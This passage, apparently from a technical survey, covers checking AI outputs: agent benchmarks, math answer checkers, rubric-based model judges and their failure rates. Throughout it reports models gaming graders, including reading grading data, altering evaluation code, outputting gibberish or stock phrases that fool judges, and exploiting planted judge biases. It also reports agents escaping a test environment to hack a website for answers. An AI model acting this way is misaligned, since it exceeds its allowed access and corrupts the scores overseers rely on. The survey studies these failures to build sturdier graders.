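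Thaman measured how often it happens. He gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, on a computer that also held the grading scripts and related files, as in many public benchmarks. The prompt didn't mention grading. Software recorded every command and file access, and fixed rules flagged exploits, such as reading the grader's data, altering evaluation code or faking an intermediate step. He scored correctness separately because an agent can get the right answer by copying it.

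Exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions, which had the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, rates ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. Gupta and Joshi's "between 0% and 22.3%" combines the lowest rate on the standard tasks with the highest rate on the harder ones. No single model's increase from zero is statistically significant, but none of the 13 rates went down. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

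Thaman then closed the gaps by restricting which files the agent could open, protecting the grading files, making the output formats strict, verifying each step and randomizing intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. On their own, the protected files and strict formats cut exploits the most, by 41.5%, followed by restricted file access at 36.9%. The rules can only catch exploits that someone anticipated, so 0.8% is a lower bound, but the improvement is still large for modest engineering work.

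The isolation around a grader sometimes has to cover more than one machine. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Besides tampering with a grader, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent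 should have respected, as with the deleted cache file. This is a broader measure than Thaman's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

Neither ranking predicts how a model will treat a particular grader. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploitable flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Rates varied widely even among flaws of the same type. Removing the opportunity to hack is therefore safer than relying on a model's record.

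### Building a check

The tests should be hidden, but the task description should state every requirement they check. To verify this, an engineer who hasn't seen the reference solution can read the description and judge whether each test follows from it. If a test doesn't, it should be removed or its requirement added to the description. Hidden inputs also leak over time, as the SWE-bench tasks did. Where a trusted reference program exists, the scorer can generate new inputs for every run and use that program to compute the expected results. Solutions then can't rely on a table of answers written in advance, and the missed-bug formula applies again.

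Once the agent has stopped, the scorer should copy the requested files to a clean machine the agent has never used and run the tests there. Thaman's grader reads only a designated output folder, recomputes the results on hidden data instead of using reported numbers, and gives no credit if an output crashes the grader. The agent's own machine should hold no answers, grading code or later versions of the project. These precautions matter most when the tests are hidden. In Thaman's longer tasks, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

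The grading software also needs to raise an error when something goes wrong. Rajan found that when part of a patch didn't apply to the code, one of his own scripts dropped that part and ran the tests on the rest. It raised no error, and the verdicts looked normal.

The last step is to test the intent as well as examples. An example test checks the answer to one input, whereas a test of intent checks a condition that every valid output must meet, like the renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on their train puzzles. For an agent that changes files or databases, the intent includes what must stay the same. A scorer can compare snapshots from before and after the run and fail the agent if anything outside the task has changed, which would have caught the deleted cache file. Some intentions, such as readable code, need a judge as well as tests.

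For the leap-year function, a test of intent could require exactly 97 leap years in any 400 consecutive years. The divide-by-four rule finds 100 and fails the test, even if whoever wrote it never thought of 1900. A function that picked the wrong 97 years would still pass, so the suite should keep 1900 and 2000 as examples.

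## Comparing an answer with a reference in canonical form

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually one number or expression, so the simplest check is to compare it with a stored reference answer. But there are many ways to write the same answer. A strict checker rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form, and loosening it makes it accept wrong answers that look similar to the reference.

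### From output to verdict

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the comparison into extracting the final answer and deciding whether it is equivalent to the reference. Rule-based checkers usually do this in four steps.

The checker first extracts the final answer from the model's output. Prompts often ask the model to put that answer in a box, using the \boxed command of LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the checker copies the contents. If there are several boxes, evaluation code from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, takes the last one. Without a box, the checker looks for phrases such as "the answer is", and it may pick up an intermediate result that the model later discarded. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

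The checker then normalizes both answers, removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final period. Next it parses them into mathematical objects that a program can calculate with. Finally it compares them. A string comparison tests whether the two texts are identical. A numeric comparison calculates both values and allows a small difference. A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero, so it can match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1.

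Here is how five answers fare in a simple version of this process.

| Answer | Reference | Where it fails | Repair | Risk of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Nowhere: the strings match | None needed | None |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | String comparison | Compare the values as numbers | The tolerance may let a near miss through |
| 50% | 1/2 | Parsing, if the parser can't read "%" or drops it and leaves 50 | Also compare with 100 times the reference | A bare "50" passes |
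| x = 1/2 | 1/2 | Comparison, because an equation is not a number | Keep only what follows "=" | "y = 1/2" passes |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Normalization, if it removes the units and leaves 3 and 180 | Convert both to minutes | Every unit needs its own rule |

Removing units also creates false positives, because "180 hours" then matches "180 minutes". Some equivalences require knowledge of the subject and can't be established by algebra. For example, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer.

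### How close two numbers have to be

Models often round decimals, so a numeric comparison needs a tolerance. With a relative tolerance r, the checker accepts an answer a for a reference g when

|a − g| ≤ r · |g|

If r is 0.0001, the checker accepts "96.12" for "96.124991", the pair that the CORE-Bench grader wrongly rejected. But when the reference is 10,000, the allowed difference is 1, so 10,001 passes too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that one of four checkers rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. That checker's average acceptance rate for such answers, 16%, does not show the threshold.

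A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, a working mathematics checker, defaults to one part in a billion, so off-by-one answers start to pass at around a billion, but "96.12" fails again.

Rounding can make a wrong answer match the reference. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs a language model to accept answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places. Taken literally, this instruction treats 0.001 and 0.004 as equal, since both round to 0.00.

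Each reference answer should be stored with its own tolerance, because no single tolerance suits every question. A count must match exactly, while a measurement needs a tolerance that fits the number of digits the question asks for.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two answers to each problem, giving 8,000 examples. GPT-4o labeled each answer correct or incorrect. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including 200 from a general science set, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

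On the answers from the strongest of the four models that supplied them, the checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer. Their precision on mathematics was about 99% or higher. Recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
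| Qwen-Math, parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify, parses LaTeX | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The string matcher averages 86% recall on the four mathematics sets, which is the paper's headline figure. The other two average 92% to 93%. All three do badly on general science, where answers are more varied.

One answer the rules failed to match was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference used the notation for choosing 4 things from n. The two expressions are equal, but the checker has to be able to parse the notation to match them.

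Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If they are right, a checker that seemed adequate for one model will wrongly reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

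*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined rejections on a larger scale. A reasoning model answered more than 250,000 problems four times each, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two language models independently reviewed these rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found only one that was wrong.

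The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. It differs from the false negative rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. If the checker accepted 700,000 correct answers, the rate would be 87,000 out of 787,000, or 11%. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

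Xin's audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to label anything. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In Math-Verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, it accepts one-half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a period. A developer can fix most of these failures with a few lines of normalization.

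The checker with the off-by-one fault accepted every rewrite it could parse, but it could not parse 12.7% of them and gave no verdict on those. A training program that counts a missing verdict as a failure would treat them as wrong answers.

A string-based checker scored best in Xin's audit, and a different one scored worst in Huang and colleagues' study. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it was designed to handle, so the string-based one lost no credit for rejecting every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. The mix of rewrites in Xin's audit also differs from what models produce, so the acceptance rates can't serve as estimates of recall in use.

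### Asking a model about the rejected answers

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept the rules' acceptances and sent only the rejections to a language model. The model can only add acceptances, so it can raise recall but cannot remove a false positive.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with Math-Verify's rules alone, and 57.3 when trained with a small reasoning model also reviewing Math-Verify's rejections. Adding the reviewer increased training time by 25.7%, but training longer with the rules alone did not close the gap.

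Xu and colleagues made the review cheaper by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do it. Using TinyV added about 6% to the training cost and raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another. Much of the gain came from a benchmark they had built from hard-to-verify answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

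Other trained models replace the rules entirely. Chen and colleagues trained their xVerify models on answers that 15 language models gave to questions from 17 benchmarks. On their mathematics test questions, Math-Verify judged 86.7% of answers correctly, and a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 96.2% correctly. On the expert-level questions that Li and colleagues collected, however, xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers when given the full response. They had evidently learned to recognize certain variants of an answer but were still unreliable on new ones.

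Better verdicts also improved training less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify to supply the reward brought a gain of only 0.8 points.

Huang and colleagues exposed a danger of the hybrid when they tried to improve it by fine-tuning the small reviewing model on labeled comparisons. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the reviewer's average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But about 450 steps into a new training run with this reviewer, the reward rose sharply while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The model in training had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the reviewer accepted as a correct answer.

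The best version saved during that run scored 55.6, barely above the rules alone. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, the best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 using the rules. The trained model did slightly worse on general science than it had before training.

The reviewer was vulnerable to this trick even before fine-tuning. In a separate test on 471 problems, meaningless symbols fooled the original version 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned version 29.5%. Yet the model trained against the original version did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak to find the trick. If so, a training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a stronger model wouldn't exploit the same reviewer.

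The same symbols fooled the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model much less often, 0.2% of the time. When it served as the reviewer, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify gives a verdict without writing its reasoning first, so a strange answer has less to disrupt. This is one training run, but it supports Huang and colleagues' advice to prefer verifiers of this kind.

A rule should still catch the obvious cases first. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes tests of a model that compared answers with references. All three of the model's errors were on empty answers, which a program can reject without using a model.

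### When the reference is wrong

If the reference is wrong, even a perfect comparison rejects the correct answer and accepts any output that repeats the mistake.

Xu and colleagues' two reviewing models turned up three such references by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found far more. Its researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad references, but 16.4% of them were correct and had been mismarked because the original references were incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of tasks that asked for database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

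Careful selection of questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies answers and was tested on difficult questions that had already been verified. Of 105 certified answers, 96 matched the reference. The other nine were defensible but followed a different convention or interpretation, or differed because of how the answer was extracted. The system's precision is 91.4% if those nine count as errors and 100% if they count as correct.

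Calculating references with a program avoids copying errors, but the program or the question can still be faulty. In *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of existing problems this way, 1,733 of 2,299 harder versions passed their first audit, and another 454 passed after repair.

Changing the checker cannot fix a bad reference. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked. An easy way to choose which references to recheck first is to look for questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the stored one.

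### When strictness is good enough

Strict matching suits training because it usually errs by denying reward to correct answers, not by rewarding wrong ones as a loose checker usually does. A model can also adapt to strict matching without harm. Gupta and Joshi report that models have learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify accepts them, which is what the developer wanted anyway.

False negatives matter in measurement when the models being compared write their answers differently. In the forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes noted a large gap between the mathematics scores of a model and its instruction-tuned version on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The organizers replied that the instruction-tuned models did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing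 Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* announced new scores for all 3,751 models ever submitted.

In training, rejecting correct answers does the most harm on hard questions, where few answers in a group are correct. Suppose the checker's recall is 0.78 and its errors are independent. If only one of eight answers is correct, the checker has a 22% chance of rejecting it. The whole group then gets no reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. The chance of this is about 5% with two correct answers and 0.2% with four. These last two figures are probably higher in practice, because correct answers to the same question tend to share the same form, so if the checker fails to recognize one, it is likely to reject the others too.

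Xu and colleagues measured this loss. Early in training, their rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while language models reviewing the same outputs found none for 35%. The gap narrowed as the model being trained improved.

It therefore makes sense to fix punctuation and spacing first, then measure recall on the outputs of the model being trained. If recall is high, the rules are enough. If it is closer to the general science results, adding a reviewing model is worth the extra cost and risk.

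### Giving the answer only one form

It is often easier to reword the question so that its answer has only one correct form than to make the checker accept every form. For example, "How long does the journey take?" can be answered with "3 hours", "180 minutes" or "three hours", but the only correct answer to "Give the journey time in minutes, as a whole number without a unit" is "180". Similarly, a question can require a fraction in lowest terms or several solutions in increasing order.

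Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the natural answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, the problem asks for m + n, so 1/2 becomes 3. This removes nearly all formatting problems, but a model that wrongly arrives at 2/1 also answers 3 and is marked correct.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used another benchmark called *VerifyBench* to measure how much a checker's accuracy depends on the type of answer. Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 83.6% of numerical answers, 72.0% of expressions, 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free text. Half of the answers of each type were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The last two scores must therefore include some other failure, most likely cases where the library returned no verdict. They show that Math-Verify is the wrong tool for multiple-choice and free-text answers, not that those answers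 are hard to check. Comparing the chosen letter with the reference is enough for multiple choice, although a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Before using a question, the developer should run the reference answer and a few equivalent versions of it through the checker. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports such a test, in which the checker accepted 247 of 248 inputs. The one it rejected had (25)/(2) in place of a LaTeX fraction. For 155 of the problems, however, the only input was the reference itself, which makes the test very easy to pass.

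Training a model only on questions with easily checked answers may make it worse at questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues trained one model on easily checked questions and another on questions prone to false negatives, using the same kind of rule-based checker for both. On their benchmark of hard-to-verify answers, the first scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. The questions came from different collections, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to rewrite hard-to-check questions where possible instead of dropping them, and to keep some whose answers have no standard form, with a model reviewing the answers the checker rejects.

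## Grading against a rubric with a model as judge

Comparing an output with a reference answer works best when a question has one correct answer. A request to explain a diagnosis or draft a letter has many good answers, so designers often have a model grade the output against a rubric instead.

### From criteria to a score

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight that reflects its importance. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria the output meets, divided by the total weight:

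score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the judge decides that the output meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a customer wants to return a faulty kettle, and the rubric for the shop's reply has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the refund deadline | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says where to send the kettle | 3 | No | Yes |
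| Apologizes for the fault | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

If the judge wrongly credits a reply with including an address, an otherwise perfect reply without one gets the same score as a perfect reply. Each wrong verdict shifts the score by that criterion's share of the total weight, so a judge's mistakes matter most on the most heavily weighted criteria.

Real rubrics are longer. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria, all written by clinicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, averaging 7.5 criteria each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with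 about 150 for safety. A response that recommends the full 780 fails the criterion on dosing, but it can still earn about a third of the points for using the right formula and the patient's data. When the score is the weighted share of criteria met, minor merits can offset a serious error unless the designer makes that error fail the whole output.

Rubrics can also list pitfalls, which are errors to avoid, and these are easy to score backwards. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' published examples, the pitfall describes the error itself, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. In another, the pitfall is an instruction not to make a certain mistake. Both have a weight of −1, so a judge that applies the second literally deducts a point from a response that avoids the mistake. For training, the researchers' rule was to word pitfalls positively and give them positive weights, which works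 only if every item follows the rule.

### Separate verdicts or a single grade

A judge can consider one criterion per call or the whole list at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and the figure equals (1 + J)/2. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with a separate call for each criterion and 70.4% with one call for the whole list. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. In all these tests the judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, which added about 7 to 9 points. The drawback of separate calls is that a rubric with ten criteria needs ten of them.

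Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking it for one overall grade from 1 to 10. Models trained on this grade did better overall than models trained on the weighted share of separate verdicts. This is consistent with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who measured whether the verdicts were right rather than how well a model learned from them. A single grade also avoids badly chosen weights, because the judge balances the criteria itself, but it doesn't show which criteria the response lost points on.

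*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a benefit and a drawback of averaging separate verdicts. Averaging reduces noise. If the judge's errors on K equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). But averaging also gives an incomplete response partial credit, even when the user needed every requirement met.

Their measurements allow a rough comparison between judging each criterion separately and judging the whole response at once. The open model GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3% of met criteria and rejected 71.7% of unmet ones. For an instruction with eight requirements, a complete response would therefore score 0.87 on average, and a response that misses one requirement would score 0.80, although a strict checker would give it 0. When the same model gave a single verdict on the whole response, it accepted 47.7% of complete responses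 and 33.8% of incomplete ones. The single verdict produces a wider gap between complete and incomplete responses (0.14 instead of 0.07), but it is also noisier, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 compared with about 0.12 for the average of eight verdicts. Relative to the noise, the eight verdicts separate the responses about twice as well. This advantage would be smaller if the judge's errors on different criteria were related.

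The results from training were similar. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions that programs can check exactly. The model scored 73.9% before training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it reached 84.2% when trained on checklist scores and 80.8% when trained on single verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 85.0% and 85.6% respectively, so the checklist was no longer necessary for this task when the judge was good enough.

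### What rubrics gain

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with several kinds of reward and tested each version on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
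| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric gained nearly 8 points. A rubric written without a reference did no better than the reference answer alone. Rubrics therefore seem to work largely by passing on expert knowledge, and a model has less of it when writing a rubric from the question alone. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, also did worse than rubrics written for each question.

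In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from the model learning what that judge accepts. Rubric training beat training on plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where this is less of a concern.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues for written criteria over a learned preference score. It recommends objective criteria that each cover only one aspect of quality, since these are easier to check. But in its early experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself.

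*RubricBench* (2026) separates the judge's errors from the rubric's by keeping the judge fixed and replacing its rubric with one that people wrote. Dash and colleagues could measure the effect of each because they knew the exact requirements behind every instruction. After 200 training steps, a reward from exact rules gave an IFEval score of 87.2%. Having GPT-OSS-120B judge those same requirements lowered the score to 86.6%, and replacing them with a checklist that DeepSeek-R1 wrote lowered it to 84.0%. With GPT-OSS-20B, the judge lowered the score by 1.3 points and the checklist by another 3.5. The checklist did more harm than the judge on this task, but both judges were fairly capable. When the untrained model acted as its own judge, training brought no improvement.

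### When the verdict is wrong

Pan and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,452 hard cases, on which four other judges had repeatedly disagreed. Balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for OpenAI's o3, or a J of 0.11 to 0.70. Judges err less often than this on ordinary work. On easier cases, a partly different group of ten judges scored between 63.8% and 89.9%. o3's score on the hard cases should be treated with some caution, because o3 was one of the two models that decided the correct labels. People agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85% of a sample, so the benchmark is little help in distinguishing judges that score near that level.

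Many criteria about format, structure and the order of items don't need a model as judge, because a program can check them exactly. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was right on 71.2% of criteria overall, but on only 66.8% of those about format and structure and 61.3% of those about the order of items.

Training against a weak judge can make wrong verdicts more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes models trained on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and compares the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were wrong acceptances and 6.8% were wrong rejections, compared with 4.8% and 3.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals during training, the study also measured how many of the criteria for which each model had just begun to receive credit were rejected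 by all three stronger judges. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The wrong acceptances fell into three groups, in similar proportions for both judges. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied, as when a reply includes "please return the kettle" and the judge infers that it gave an address. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

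A judge can even accept a response with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens, most of them stock phrases that only announce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had been rewarding them. The researchers then gave several judges ten such phrases and punctuation marks as answers to questions from various subjects. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 51% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, but on another set of questions o1 accepted one phrase 10.8% of the time. These judges could compare each response with a reference answer, as could the reviewing models that accepted gibberish as correct mathematics answers.

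Zhao and colleagues largely fixed this problem with further training. They took 20,000 model responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled those sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge rejected nearly all the empty answers and still agreed closely with human graders. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning can improve a judge's ordinary verdicts, but neither asking a judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably protected against these tricks.

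Most judge biases are less obvious. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted some to see which ones a model would learn to exploit. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score on the rubric alone stalled or fell. The table gives the training step at which this began.

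| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| A particular layout | 301 | Never |
| Praise for the response itself | 478 | 460 |

The timing depended on how often the feature appeared in good responses early in training. The odds of self-praise in successful responses were about half those in unsuccessful ones, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it. The words and blessings were about equally common in both. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held within each task.

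Once the model had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly, except for the layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. Self-praise did the most damage despite starting late. On HealthBench, the model trained with that bias scored 36.1%, compared with 47.4% after training without a planted bias and 42.8% before any training. A trial run of 200 steps would have missed three of the six cases, so a short run that shows no exploitation is poor evidence that a judge is safe for a long one.

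### When the rubric is wrong

In the medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics well, and the three stronger judges confirmed most of the trained model's gains. Those judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it.

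On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The same three judges made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. They might prefer short answers, which would explain some of the loss in conciseness but not the drop in factual correctness.

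A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on whether a claim was true. It is much easier to list everything an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for including something to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. These figures show a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem.

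HealthBench may not reveal this fault, because 76.1% of its weight is on presence criteria. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained version. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains are open to the same doubt. They also found that removing pitfalls from the training rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the pitfalls, which a model had written, were too vague to catch real mistakes. But HealthBench mostly rewards presence, so it might not have registered the benefit of better pitfalls.

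A rubric can also fail by giving good and excellent answers the same score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring errors among the best outputs cause most of the harm in training. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(score/β), where β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, outputs from the original top tenth make up 63% of what the trained model produces, and those from the bottom half make up less than 1%. Mixing up two of the best answers therefore affects the trained model much more than mixing up two bad ones, which has almost no effect.

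Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asking it to add criteria that distinguished them. For example, if two replies about the kettle both give the address but only one includes a prepaid label, including a label could become a new criterion. The researchers measured how often a model trained with each rubric beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

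| Training | General prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |

The initial rubric worked less well than imitating strong answers, which is a reason to be wary of rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the results favor its own standard of quality. The HealthBench score, which is based on clinicians' criteria, rose less sharply, from 30.0% with the initial rubric to 35.1% with the most refined one. This kind of refinement also tends to add things an answer should include, so criteria about errors are still needed.

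### Writing the rubric

The rubric writer should start with a trusted reference answer and several strong responses from different models, and look for what makes the best ones better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* found that a model wrote more objective and narrowly focused criteria when it could see candidate responses than when it saw only the instruction.

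Each criterion should require the response to state one specific thing. "Explains the returns process and apologizes" should be split into two criteria, and the one about returns should name the steps. Dash and colleagues warn against criteria for qualities the task didn't ask for, such as whether a list of facts about Paris is engaging. A program should check word limits, ordering and layout.

The next step is to write criteria that penalize false statements, irrelevant material and unnecessary length. The judge needs the source documents to check facts. There is stronger evidence that rubrics neglect these faults than that any particular remedy works, so the weights need testing. The rubric's writer can draft a response that meets every criterion for what to include but contains a serious error, then calculate its score. If the score is high, the error should carry more weight or fail the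 response outright.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call is safer, especially with a weaker judge. Before training, someone who hasn't seen the rubric should compare a few high-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones, since disagreement with the scores may point to something the rubric leaves out. During training, a stronger judge from another model family can regrade a sample, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 steps. Regrading catches wrong verdicts, but both judges use the same rubric, so the comparison by someone who hasn't seen it also needs repeating.

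In the kettle example, the criterion "says where to send the kettle" would become "gives the returns address listed in the shop's policy", and the judge would get a copy of the policy. A new criterion would require the reply to promise only what the policy offers. A reply with the wrong refund deadline would fail overall, even if it apologized politely.

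## Pairwise preference: asking which of two outputs is better

The shop could show an employee two draft replies about the kettle and ask which one she would send, instead of writing a rubric. She doesn't have to list what makes a reply good or decide what a 7 out of 10 means. A language model can make this choice too. A single choice carries little information, but thousands of them can be combined to place many outputs, or many models, on one scale.

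### From choices to a scale

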